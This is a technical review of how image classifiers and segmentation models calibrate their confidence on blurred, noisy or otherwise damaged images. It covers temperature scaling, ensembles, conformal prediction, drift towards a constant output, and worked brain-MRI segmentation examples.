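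Suppose a two-class model always scores its chosen class 3 points above the other on clean images. Its confidence is then 1/(1 + e⁻³), or 0.95, but it is right on only 88% of them. Scaling with T = 1.5 shrinks the gap to 2 and the confidence to 0.88, which matches the accuracy. Now suppose blur reduces the raw gap to 1.8 and accuracy to 60%. The same T lowers the confidence from 0.86 to 0.77, which is still 17 percentage points too high. The blurred images need a T of about 4.4, which the developer could not have determined from the clean images.

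The model in this example became less certain on blurred images: its entropy after scaling was 0.54 nats, up from 0.37 on clean ones. But its calibration got worse, with ECE rising from about 0 to 0.17, because accuracy fell by 28 points and confidence by only 11. A model can therefore become more uncertain and more overconfident at the same time.

Temperature scaling also can't help a two-class model to pick out its errors, since dividing by T leaves the images in the same order of confidence. (With more classes the order can change somewhat.)

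### What happened on the damaged images

The table gives the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of ECE across the 80 damaged versions. The 25th percentile roughly reflects mild damage and the 75th severe damage, though some corruptions are much harder than others at the same intensity.

| Method | CIFAR-10: quarter | Half | Three quarters | ImageNet: quarter | Half | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
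| Plain softmax | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| SVI | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Last-layer SVI | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.065 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

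Calibration and accuracy worsened for every method as damage increased. Most methods performed similarly on mildly damaged images, but ensembles did better than the rest as the damage grew, and they also had the highest accuracy. Temperature scaling did considerably better than plain softmax, though ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout tended to do better still. Ovadia and colleagues judged the last-layer methods worse than plain softmax on damaged images, but the ECE of these methods was mostly about the same as that of plain softmax, and last-layer dropout was clearly better on ImageNet.

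A method can have a low ECE and still do poorly on other measures. The Brier score is the squared distance between a model's probabilities and the correct answer (1 for the right class, 0 for the others), so it also penalises uninformative predictions. On ImageNet, Monte Carlo dropout had less than half the median ECE of plain softmax, but its median Brier score was slightly worse, at 0.754 against 0.733. The ensemble scored 0.667, the best of the six methods.

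Increasing an ensemble to as many as 50 networks kept improving the Brier score on images with Gaussian blur, but five networks gave most of the benefit. Extra forward passes brought diminishing returns beyond about five for dropout and SVI, and barely helped the last-layer methods. On blurred images, confident predictions from ensembles and dropout were correct more often than those from the other methods. For selective prediction, this accuracy matters more than the ECE.

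An ensemble of ten contains ten times as many weights as one network, so its lead might have come from size alone. To check, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the plain and dropout networks for CIFAR-10. The wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium to heavy damage. The benefit seems to come from averaging networks that differ, though this means running every image through all of them.

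The ranking was different on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, which the team rotated and shifted sideways. SVI was the least accurate method on undamaged digits but did best once the shift was large. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, extended ensembles of separately trained networks. They searched around each trained network for a region of weight settings that fit the data equally well, and drew extra ensemble members from it. On blurred CIFAR-10 images, this beat a standard deep ensemble at every intensity. Each extension of the region took only 10 rounds of training, compared with 200 for a new network.

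### Models that start out underconfident

The plain ResNets were overconfident, and corruption made them more so. Some later models are underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older networks (ResNet-50, the Vision Transformer and the Swin Transformer) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) on 19 types of corruption at five severities. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, but its confidence averaged only about 77%, which gave it an ECE of 0.094.

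As severity rose, ECE rose in the older networks and fell in the newer ones. Accuracy dropped faster than confidence in both groups, but the newer models had started out underconfident, so the drop brought their accuracy closer to their confidence. For example, if ConvNeXt's accuracy fell from 86% to 75% and its confidence from 77% to 72%, its ECE would shrink from 0.09 to 0.03. This reduction in ECE does not make confidence a better guide to which answers are wrong.

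Temperature scaling removes the initial underconfidence and the protection it gave. It cut ConvNeXt's ECE on clean images from 0.094 to 0.016, but it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at severities 4 and 5, respectively. *TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) reports the same reversal in a Vision Transformer, whose ECE fell from 0.058 on clean images to 0.028 at severity 5 without scaling but rose from 0.034 to 0.101 with it.

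The Vision Transformer that Hekler and colleagues tested had the same design, ViT-B/16, but its ECE rose with severity. The two teams probably used versions that had been trained differently. A model's design alone is therefore not enough to predict which way its calibration will move, so calibration has to be measured on damaged images.

Ziomek and colleagues propose TrustMix, a correction that varies from image to image. It measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images, and moves the output towards a vague default prediction as the distance grows. It learns how quickly to do this from clean images alone, relying on the unusual ones among them. Removing these unusual images from the fitting set worsened results on damaged images more than removing the same number at random. The table gives the ECE on clean images and at severity 5. CIFAR-100 is similar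 to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, severity 5 | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.063 | 0.288 | 0.058 | 0.028 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.041 | 0.225 | 0.034 | 0.101 |
| TrustMix | 0.033 | 0.192 | 0.018 | 0.021 |

On ImageNet, TrustMix avoids the harm that temperature scaling does. On CIFAR-100, even the corrected network remains badly calibrated, and the difference between TrustMix and temperature scaling over three training runs was within statistical noise.

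The good calibration of newer models may not fully carry over to specialised images. Hekler and colleagues retrained some of the same models on photographs of skin lesions and damaged the test pictures in 15 ways. The ECE rose with the error rate in every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They conclude that the earlier robustness came from extensive training on similar pictures, not from the design of the networks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of pretrained satellite-image models, also found poor calibration, with an ECE of 0.400 under artificial cloud at severity 3. Temperature scaling fitted on clear images left the ECE at 0.403, and ensembles helped only in part.

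Pretraining still seems to help calibration. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks, including mammograms and retinal photographs, and tested them on real changes such as a new scanner or hospital. Models that started from a large pretrained network were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and ensembles of such models gave the best results overall. Calibrating each member before averaging worked better than calibrating the average. For a single model, adding a few unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration images was the most effective step. Improving calibration on changed images often worsened it on familiar ones.

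### Outlining camouflaged animals

Calibration under damage has also become a concern for models that locate objects. *COD10K-C* (Sayem, 2026) tests models that find camouflaged animals and mark their pixels. The benchmark applies eight corruptions at five severities to 2,026 pictures. Sayem measures accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the sum of the two areas. A perfect score is 1.

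| Model | Dice, clean | Dice, damaged | ECE, clean | ECE, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINet-v2 | 0.734 | 0.644 | 0.024 | 0.039 |
| ZoomNet | 0.699 | 0.593 | 0.026 | 0.037 |
| PFNet | 0.681 | 0.573 | 0.031 | 0.042 |
| RobustCODLite | 0.685 | 0.632 | 0.029 | 0.035 |

The ECE rose for all four models, but by much less than for the classifiers. The small numbers are only weak reassurance if the ECE is averaged over pixels, as is usual for this task. Most pixels are background that a model easily gets right, so a badly outlined animal hardly changes the average.

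JPEG compression did more harm in Sayem's tests than in Dodge and Karam's tests of classifiers, even though Sayem used no quality factor below 20. SINet-v2's Dice score averaged 0.636 under JPEG compression, compared with 0.730 under fog and 0.549 under motion blur. A camouflaged animal differs from its surroundings mainly in fine texture and faint edges, which compression and blur remove.

RobustCODLite, Sayem's own model, had the smallest rise in expected calibration error (ECE). It has a second output that learns to predict where the outline will be wrong. Training on this output, together with a penalty for changing confident answers when an image is corrupted, lowered ECE on corrupted images by 0.004. But RobustCODLite also trained on the same eight corruptions, up to severity 4, while the other three models were used as published, so its smaller rise is little evidence of how well it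 would handle other kinds of corruption.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers. A developer sets aside some calibration images with known answers and notes how much probability the model gave to the correct class on each. For a new image, every candidate label y then gets a p-value:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{calibration images with } p_{\text{correct}} \le p_y\}}{n + 1}$$

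Here n is the number of calibration images. Suppose n is 99 and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.3. If the correct class got 0.3 or less on seven calibration images, the p-value of "cat" is 8/100, or 0.08. The prediction set at an error level of 5% contains every label with a p-value above 0.05, so it includes "cat". The set at an error level of 10% excludes "cat" because 0.08 is below 0.10.

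The 5% set is guaranteed to contain the right answer at least 95% of the time, on average, whatever the model. This guarantee requires new images to be of the same kind as the calibration images, so it does not hold when the model is calibrated on sharp pictures and then given blurred ones. The sets might still be useful as a warning if they grew larger on damaged images.

In *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) tested whether uncertainty can flag damaged images. They calibrated a 56-layer ResNet on 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images and evaluated it on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, the small-image counterpart of ImageNet-C. They used AUROC to measure how well uncertainty separated damaged images from clean ones, which does not show whether the prediction sets contained the right answer.

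| Uncertainty score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best combination of all the p-values | 0.689 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.686 |
| One minus confidence | 0.686 |
| Size of the set at 1% error | 0.653 |
| Size of the set at 5% error | 0.516 |
| Size of the set at 10% error | 0.500 |

At the 10% level, set size did not help detect damage because it was the same for clean and damaged images. Chau and colleagues count an empty set as containing the top label, and this network's sets rarely need a second label to include the correct one nine times in ten. Using all the p-values recovers the lost information, but the result is barely better than ordinary entropy. The best score is higher for the damaged image in only about 69% of random pairs of clean and damaged images. That average includes mild damage, which is hard to detect and may do little harm. Still, a clinic that used such a score to reject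 poor photographs would also have to reject many good ones.

### Uncertainty about captions

Predicted uncertainty can also fall again when the damage becomes extreme. *BEiTScore++* (Gomes, Martins and Zerva, 2026) presents a model that rates how well a caption fits a picture, from 0 to 1. The model also gives an interval meant to contain the human rating 90% of the time, and a wider interval indicates more uncertainty. For the larger version of the model, the correlation between interval width and the size of the error ranged from about 0.25 to 0.57 on undamaged pictures from five collections.

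Gomes and colleagues blurred pictures from 3,624 picture-caption pairs. At blur level 10, the median interval width rose from about 0.40 to 0.45. At level 20, where the pictures were severely distorted, the intervals narrowed again, their widths varied much more from picture to picture, and the average rating fell. Gomes and colleagues suggest that the model could no longer detect what the caption described and so predicted with confidence that the two did not match. A filter that rejected pictures with wide intervals would therefore catch some moderately blurred pictures but miss some severely distorted ones.

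In the original collection, human raters gave many captions a zero, and blurring the images could simply have reinforced the model's low scores for them. The team removed many of these pairs before the test, so the intervals might widen less in ordinary use, where there are more poor captions.

Salt-and-pepper noise, JPEG compression, covered patches and warping each widened the intervals by only 0.01 to 0.03 on average. Changes in contrast didn't affect the width, and other colour changes had little effect. This is reasonable if the objects remain recognisable, since the caption is then as easy to check as before. These small effects also mean that the width can't serve as a general measure of picture quality.

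## Why outputs often become less certain on degraded images

Most classifiers in these tests became less confident as damage increased, even those trained only on undamaged pictures. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. As inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs tend to drift towards one fixed answer, whatever the picture shows. That answer is often close to what they call the optimal constant solution (OCS), the best answer the network could give without seeing the picture.

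### The best answer without a picture

Training adjusts a network to minimise a loss L, a penalty for the gap between its output and the correct label y. The OCS is the single output f that gives the lowest average loss over all N training labels:

$$f^* = \arg\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

Classifiers normally train on the negative log-likelihood, for which the optimal constant solution (OCS) is the share of each class in the training data. Suppose 95% of the training images show healthy patients and 5% show diseased ones. Predicting (0.95, 0.05) for every image gives an average loss of 0.20 nats, compared with 0.69 for (0.5, 0.5). Predicting (0.99, 0.01) gives 0.24, because the loss on the rare diseased cases is so high.

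The OCS depends on the task. For a model that estimates a person's age from a photograph and gives a margin of error, it is the average age in the training set, with a margin as wide as the spread of those ages.

With ten equally common classes, the OCS gives each a probability of 0.1, and its entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the highest possible. Kang and colleagues measure how far a prediction p lies from the OCS q with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for K equally common classes has a simple form:

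$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}=\ln K-H(p)$$

A prediction with an entropy of 0.3 nats is therefore 2.0 nats away from the OCS. On balanced data, outputs drifting towards the OCS and average entropy rising are the same finding, but they are not equivalent when some classes are more common than others.

### Eight datasets

Kang and colleagues tested the idea on eight training datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews. They trained the networks on one kind of input and tested them on another, such as sketches instead of photographs, clip art instead of product pictures, or skin photographs of patients from other countries. Only two of the eight tests, CIFAR-10-C and a set of faces with Gaussian blur, used deliberately degraded images.

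The researchers measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a simple classifier to tell its inputs from the training inputs. A score of 0.5 means the classifier can't tell the two sets apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. As the score rose, the networks' outputs moved closer to the optimal constant solution (OCS), the single output that would minimize average training loss if the network ignored its input. The trend held for convolutional networks and transformers, and for three loss functions.

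In the models that predicted a margin of error, the margin grew on unfamiliar inputs, which would not happen if such inputs simply made all of a network's outputs smaller. Smaller outputs could explain the uncertainty of a balanced classifier, because raw scores near zero give every class a nearly equal probability.

These results are averages over whole test sets, so they don't show whether uncertainty can be used to identify an individual bad photograph or wrong answer.

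### How the signal shrinks

Each layer of a network multiplies the features it receives by a table of weights and adds numbers called biases, which are the same for every picture. After training, the weights respond strongly to only a few directions in feature space, and the features of familiar pictures mostly lie along those directions.

Suppose a layer responds to the first of two features and ignores the second. A sharp picture with features (4, 1) produces a signal of 4, while a blurred copy with features (1, 4) produces a signal of 1, even though its features are just as strong overall. This loss compounds across layers. If each of three layers halves the blurred picture's signal relative to the sharp one's, the final signal is an eighth as strong as the sharp picture's, while the biases are unchanged.

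Kang and colleagues checked the steps of this account on rotated handwritten digits and noisy CIFAR-10 images. As the rotation or noise increased, a smaller share of the features lay along the weights' main directions, and the signal in the later layers weakened. They also calculated what the last layers would output from their biases alone, with all incoming features set to zero, and found that it closely matched the OCS. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet behaved similarly when tested on sketches. Dodge and Karam's Persian cat example also fits this account, since the effect of blur grew from layer to layer.

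They also proved a version of the result for simplified networks, in which each layer responds almost only to a single direction after training. In these networks, the final bias depends only on the training examples that are hardest to separate. This bias matches the OCS if those examples have the same mix of classes as the whole training set, which the proof assumes.

There is a simple reason for familiar pictures to have strong features in the first place. Training pushes the features to be long, because longer features give larger raw scores and hence a higher probability for the correct class, as *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) explains. Nothing pushes up the features of pictures outside the training data. (Some face recognition systems use the length of the features as a measure of photo quality.)

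A weak signal can spread the probabilities over the classes while the answers remain concentrated in a few. If every noisy picture gets nearly the same output, the model picks whichever class is slightly ahead in that output every time. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) reports something like this for a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10. Gaussian noise lowered the model's accuracy from 93.7% to 41.6%, and it assigned many pictures from other classes to a single one (frogs, going by the paper's numbering). The paper gives no confidences for these answers, so nearly identical outputs are only one possible explanation.

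The same feature shrinkage that raises entropy can lower a warning score based on distance. Some detectors measure how far a picture's features lie from the average features of each training class. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) scaled down the features of unfamiliar pictures and found that, at about half the original length, the detector accepted all of the pictures as familiar. Scaling every picture's features to the same length before measuring the distance greatly improved detection.

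### When most patients are healthy

If 95% of the training images are healthy and 5% are diseased, the constant answer is "healthy" with 95% confidence, and its entropy is only 0.20 nats. A classifier could therefore confidently label a photograph as healthy even when it is too blurred to show anything. This is an inference from the theory; Kang and colleagues didn't test such a diagnostic classifier.

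Suppose the biases alone favour "healthy" by 2.94 points of raw score, which gives the 95% probability of "healthy". Suppose also that a sharp image of a diseased patient adds 6 points for "diseased", and a sharp image of a healthy one adds 3 points for "healthy". Damage reduces the image's contribution but does not change the biases.

| Signal left | Diseased patient: probability of "healthy" | Entropy | Healthy patient: probability of "healthy" | Entropy |
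|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.997 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| 20% | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| 0% | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

For the diseased patient, entropy rises and then falls. A clinic that reviewed every image above 0.3 nats would catch this patient at moderate damage but miss them when the image was completely ruined. Average entropy over all the clinic's patients would still rise at every step, from 0.03 to 0.20, so a test of average uncertainty would not reveal the problem. A threshold of 0.15 would catch the ruined images, but the clinic might not think to set it that low, because 95% confidence sounds safe.

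The 95% is still correct if ruined photographs are equally common among healthy and diseased patients. The model would then be calibrated on those photographs but uninformative, like a model that ignores the image and always returns the class frequencies.

Experiments with unfamiliar pictures give the inference some support. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class had 100 times as many pictures as the rarest. For three different detectors, when the detector failed to reject an unfamiliar picture, the network tended to put the picture in one of the common classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning* (Miao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem. However, the unfamiliar pictures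 showed things outside the training classes and were not damaged.

In practice, the effect might be weaker. Developers of medical models often show the network extra copies of the rare cases, which moves the constant answer towards 50:50. If the hardest training examples include more than their share of diseased patients, as seems likely, the biases would also favour "healthy" by less than expected from the class frequencies.

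### Paying a model to abstain

Since the OCS depends on the loss, a developer can choose a loss whose constant answer is a cautious one. Kang and colleagues tried this with a task in which a right answer earns +1, a wrong one −4 and abstaining 0. If the most likely class has probability p, the expected reward for naming it is

$$p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot(-4)=5p-4$$

This is positive only when p is above 0.8, so answering is worthwhile only above 80% confidence. In general, a penalty of c for a wrong answer gives a threshold of c/(1 + c).

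Researchers trained a network to predict the reward for each option, including abstaining, and to take the option with the highest prediction. A correct label earned 1, a wrong label −4, and abstaining 0. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction is therefore 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. A network whose outputs drift to these values on degraded images will abstain, even if it was never trained on such images or taught to be cautious with them.

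As predicted, on CIFAR-10 and three other image datasets, the reward-predicting network abstained more often as the inputs became less familiar, while an ordinary classifier almost never abstained. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images, and the gap widened as the images changed. To set an upper limit, Kang and colleagues calibrated a classifier on the changed images themselves and gave it the best possible threshold. The reward predictor came fairly close to this limit.

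The comparison puts the ordinary classifier at a disadvantage, because it had to name a class however low its confidence. If it had been allowed to abstain below 80% confidence, it would have abstained on some images too, and probably more often as the degradation grew. Kang and colleagues don't present their method as the best available. Their experiment does show that the drift is regular enough to base a method on, at least when the classes are balanced.

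At the clinic, where 95% of patients are healthy, the same rewards would lead the network to call every ruined image healthy. The expected reward for that answer is 5 × 0.95 − 4 = +0.75, which is more than the reward for abstaining. The network would abstain by default only if the penalty for a wrong "healthy" were more than 19 times the reward for a right one.

### Unfamiliar pictures and ambiguous ones

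A network can also become less certain because its training included degraded images. If blurred cats and blurred dogs look alike in the training data, the network minimizes its loss by splitting the probability between the two. This learned ambiguity doesn't depend on the image being unfamiliar.

Learned ambiguity and drift towards the OCS should spread the probability differently. After moderate blur, learned ambiguity might give "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.5 each and rule out "truck", for an entropy of 0.69 nats. Drift towards the OCS raises the probability of "truck" as well. Training should also affect the two differently. Blur should be less unfamiliar to a model trained on blurred web photographs, so any rise in its uncertainty would have to come mainly from what it learned about missing detail.

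Developers can build learned ambiguity in on purpose. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification*, shifted training pictures partly out of the frame and lowered the target probability of the correct class to match:

$$p = 1-(1-p_{\min})(1-v)^2$$

v is the share of the picture still visible, and p_min is the probability of guessing right by chance. With 100 classes, the target is 0.95 when 77% of the picture is visible, 0.75 when half is, and 0.01 when nothing is. The curve roughly follows how people's accuracy falls as more of an object disappears. On CIFAR-100, training with these targets cut the error of a ResNet-18 from 20.8% to 18.3%, and combined with another training method it more than halved the ECE. The gains may not add to those of other techniques. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (Siedel et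 al., 2025) found that the method helps less when training already combines several kinds of altered picture.

Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues (2024), in *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties*, come closest to measuring the two effects separately. They attached a small network to a finished classifier and trained it to predict which pictures would give the classifier a higher loss. The network's predicted uncertainty rose steadily as they blurred pictures, covered parts of them, added noise or zoomed in, though its training had included only zooming. It also tended to be higher for photographs that human labellers found ambiguous (AUROC 0.70). But it was no higher for new datasets than for its training data (AUROC 0.503).

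That looks like ambiguity without unfamiliarity. Some doubt remains because the new datasets contained mostly clear photographs of birds, cars and products, and a sharp picture of an unknown bird is less unfamiliar than a picture full of noise.

A medical model may avoid a confident "healthy" on a poor image if it has learned that such images are ambiguous. *DR|GRADUATE* (2019) describes a network that grades diabetic eye disease and outputs an uncertainty with each grade. Its training photographs came from ordinary practice, and some were out of focus or badly exposed. When a photograph was largely obscured and showed no sign of disease, the network tended to grade it healthy, but with high uncertainty. In one collection that an expert had sorted by quality, uncertainty averaged 0.75 for poor photographs and 0.30 for good ones. Lowering the contrast had no clear effect, probably because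 the training had already varied brightness and contrast. The developers also balanced the grades early in training, so this network does not cleanly test the 95% calculation.

### Where the pattern fails

Kang and colleagues' finding that outputs drift towards a cautious constant is compatible with the older finding that networks can be extremely confident far from their training data. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reviews the reason for the older finding. Many networks are made of straight-line pieces, and the outermost piece continues forever, so the gap between two raw scores can grow without limit as the input moves outwards. Blur can't move an image outwards in this way, because averaging never makes a pixel brighter than the brightest or darker than the darkest. For ordinary image damage, Kang and colleagues' finding is the more relevant one.

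The paper reports two exceptions. One is adversarial images, which someone has altered by small, calculated amounts to mislead a network. On digits altered this way, the internal signals grew stronger and the outputs moved away from the OCS, presumably because the alterations line up with the directions that the weights respond to. A network can therefore give a wrong answer with high confidence on an adversarial image.

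The other exception occurred without an attacker, in the network that estimates age. Blurring the face weakened the signals as expected, but impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels to extreme values, strengthened them, moved the predictions further from the OCS and raised the estimated ages. Kang and colleagues suspect the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, damage raises uncertainty only when it doesn't resemble a feature the network has learned to detect, which is hard to know in advance.

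Blur can also lower uncertainty by making the task easier. *Sources of Uncertainty in 3D Scene Reconstruction* (2024) studies models that learn a scene from photographs and predict each pixel's colour and a variance for it. Adding noise to the photographs raised the average variance, but blurring them lowered it, since blurred pixels vary less and are easier to predict. The variance correctly describes the colours in the blurred photographs, but it doesn't measure the detail they have lost.

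Variational autoencoders (VAEs) can fail to become less certain on degraded images. A VAE compresses a picture into a short list of hidden numbers and rebuilds the picture from them. For each hidden number it gives a best estimate and a spread, which is its uncertainty. *Remedying Uncertainty Representations in Visual Inference Through Explaining-Away Variational Autoencoders* (Catoni, Martos and colleagues, 2024) reports on a VAE trained on chest X-rays and then tested on blurred or noisy versions. Its uncertainty stayed low and almost flat, even when the X-rays were no longer recognisable.

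The simplest possible case shows how this can happen. Take one hidden number, with a variance of 1 before the model receives any picture. Let the model rebuild the picture by multiplying that number by a, and let the pixels carry noise of width σ. The variance that remains after the model receives a picture is

$$\frac{1}{1+a^2/\sigma^2}$$

The formula for the uncertainty doesn't depend on the image, so it gives the same value for a sharp X-ray and a badly degraded one. When a/σ = 3, that value is always 0.1.

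Catoni and colleagues added another hidden number, a scale s that multiplies the whole rebuilt picture. In the simple case, a² in the formula becomes s²a². The variance is still 0.1 at s = 1, but it rises to 0.92 at s = 0.1, close to its starting value of 1. The model estimates s from the picture, and s falls when the contrast is low or when the rebuilt picture doesn't resemble the original. On the X-rays, the uncertainty of this "explaining-away" VAE rose steadily with both blur and noise.

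Catoni and colleagues also merged pairs of handwritten digits. Uncertainty should peak somewhere between the two digits, and it did for 44 of the 45 pairs with the new model and 14 with the standard one. Monte Carlo dropout did not fix the standard model's uncertainty in this test or in one with unfamiliar pictures. The improvement carried over to a classifier that took the hidden numbers as input. Its entropy was higher on merged digits and unfamiliar pictures. They did not test whether the improvement would also make a diagnosis from a blurred X-ray less certain.

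## Brain MRI segmentation with simulated and real scan defects

Segmentation means labelling every pixel of an image, for instance as tumour or healthy tissue, to outline an object. Doctors use outlines of brain tumours to track growth and to plan surgery or radiotherapy. The usual measure of accuracy is the Dice score, which Sayem also used for camouflaged animals. It is twice the overlap between the marked area and the true area, divided by the sum of the two areas. If a tumour covers 100 pixels and a network marks 80, of which 70 are correct, the score is 140/180, or 0.78. An outline that misses the tumour entirely scores 0.

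Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal tested whether uncertainty exposes bad outlines on degraded brain scans. They used 60 simulated heads, 49 of them with a tumour, rather than real patients. The simulator computed how each head would look in four types of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). They took 2,400 slices of 128 by 128 pixels from these volumes. They trained on slices from 42 heads, tuned on eight heads and tested on 400 slices from the other ten.

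The study compared U-Net, a standard network for medical segmentation, with Attention U-Net, which adds learned gates that suppress irrelevant parts of the image. On clean slices, U-Net scored 0.988 and Attention U-Net scored 0.990. Simulated tumours have cleaner edges than real ones, so both scores are probably higher than they would be on hospital scans.

### Eight kinds of simulated damage

Each corruption imitates a fault that might occur in a hospital scan. Random noise represents the effect of heat in the sensor, blur along a line represents a patient moving, and black patches (occlusion) represent signal lost near metal implants. To measure uncertainty, Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal ran 30 Monte Carlo dropout passes on 120 slices that contained tumour, both clean and at severity 3. They scored each slice by its average entropy over all pixels, and counted it as failed if its Dice score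 was below 0.65. This threshold is lenient, since they cite 0.75 to 0.86 as the minimum generally needed for radiotherapy planning.

The table gives the results for Attention U-Net. The last column is the correlation between a slice's entropy and its error (one minus its Dice score).

| Damage at severity 3 | Average Dice | AUROC for finding failed slices | Correlation of entropy with error |
|---|---|---|---|
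| None | 0.982 | no failures | 0.02 |
| Contrast shift | 0.205 | 0.992 | 0.83 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.911 | 0.843 | 0.53 |
| Occlusion | 0.793 | 0.293 | −0.29 |
| Motion blur | 0.948 | 0.252 | −0.10 |
| Low resolution | 0.932 | 0.160 | −0.14 |
| Defocus blur | 0.948 | 0.109 | −0.16 |
| Brightness shift | 0.981 | no failures | −0.07 |
| JPEG compression | 0.980 | no failures | −0.03 |

Six kinds of damage caused failures. Entropy predicted those failures well for only two kinds, and for the other four it ranked failed slices worse than chance. The paper's abstract recommends uncertainty as a practical safety layer but gives only the Gaussian noise figures, 0.843 and 0.53.

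Under defocus blur, a failed slice had higher entropy than a good one in only 11% of pairs. A reviewer who started with the most uncertain slices would therefore reach the failures near the end, later than if they had picked slices at random. Starting with the least uncertain slices would help with blur, but it would put the failures last under noise or a contrast shift, and a hospital doesn't know in advance which defect it will get.

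The strength of the evidence for reversed rankings depends on the number of failures. Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal give no counts, but the scores suggest a single failure each for motion blur, low resolution and defocus blur. With one failed slice among 120, the AUROC has to be a multiple of 1/119, and 30/119, 19/119 and 13/119 round to the published scores of 0.252, 0.160 and 0.109. For defocus blur, no number of failures from two to six would give the published score. If so, the failed slice under defocus blur ranked 107th out of 120 from most to least uncertain. That is a poor result, but one slice is very weak evidence of where the next failure would rank.

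The correlations are a better guide because they use all 120 slices. Among 120 independent slices, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.18 in either direction, so the values for the two blurs and low resolution are compatible with no relationship. The correlation of −0.29 for occlusion is less likely to be due to chance, although slices from the same head resemble one another, which allows chance to produce larger correlations. Entropy therefore seems to have been useless for the blurred slices and probably misleading for the partly covered ones.

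Under contrast shift, the average Dice score was 0.205, so at least 83 of the 120 slices must have failed. Entropy separated the failed slices almost perfectly from the rest, but a hospital would have little need to sort slices one by one when most of the batch is unusable.

In a single pass without dropout, Attention U-Net's Dice score under the same noise was 0.486, compared with 0.911 in the table. Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal attribute the higher score to averaging 30 passes. The choice of slices may matter more, because the single-pass figure covers all 400 test slices, and only about 47% of the slices in the collection contain tumour. If a healthy slice scores 1 when the network leaves it empty and 0 when it marks a tumour there, false tumours in about nine out of ten healthy slices would explain the whole gap. Under the same scoring rule, the single-pass score under occlusion would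 be 0.90 if the healthy slices stayed empty, which matches the published 0.900. If this explanation is right, the most common error under noise was marking a tumour in a healthy slice, and the failure test left those slices out.

Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal also report that sending the most uncertain 25% of slices to an expert left a set with an average Dice score of 0.994, up from 0.990 for all slices. They measured this on clean images, where no slice had failed and the worst outline scored 0.887. The slices sent for review must have averaged about 0.98, so the expert would have been checking outlines that were already excellent. The gain on damaged slices is unknown, and under occlusion the policy could easily have left the worst outlines unreviewed while the expert checked good ones.

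### One score from thousands of pixels

The averaging step may explain the poor rankings. A network's uncertainty is mostly along the edge of a tumour. In the one slice that Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal examined closely, entropy was 1.8 times as high at the boundary as in the interior. A large tumour has a long edge, so it raises the slice's average entropy even when the outline is good. A small tumour barely affects the average, but a tiny mistake greatly lowers its Dice score.

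In a hypothetical example, two round tumours have radii of 20 and 3 pixels, and blur makes the network draw each outline one pixel inside the true edge. The uncertain pixels form a ring two pixels wide around each true edge, and each of these pixels has an entropy of 0.5.

| | Large tumour | Small tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Dice score | 0.95 | 0.62, a failure |
| Uncertain pixels | about 251 | about 38 |
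| Entropy averaged over the slice | 0.0077 | 0.0012 |

The failed slice has less than a sixth of the good one's uncertainty. This explanation is an inference, because nobody has checked whether the failures in the blurred scans were small tumours, but other work has found the same bias. *ValUES* (2024), a framework for testing uncertainty in segmentation, found that the summed uncertainty of lung nodules rose with their size, and that dividing by size removed the link. Averaging over a whole slice doesn't remove the bias, because every slice has the same number of pixels.

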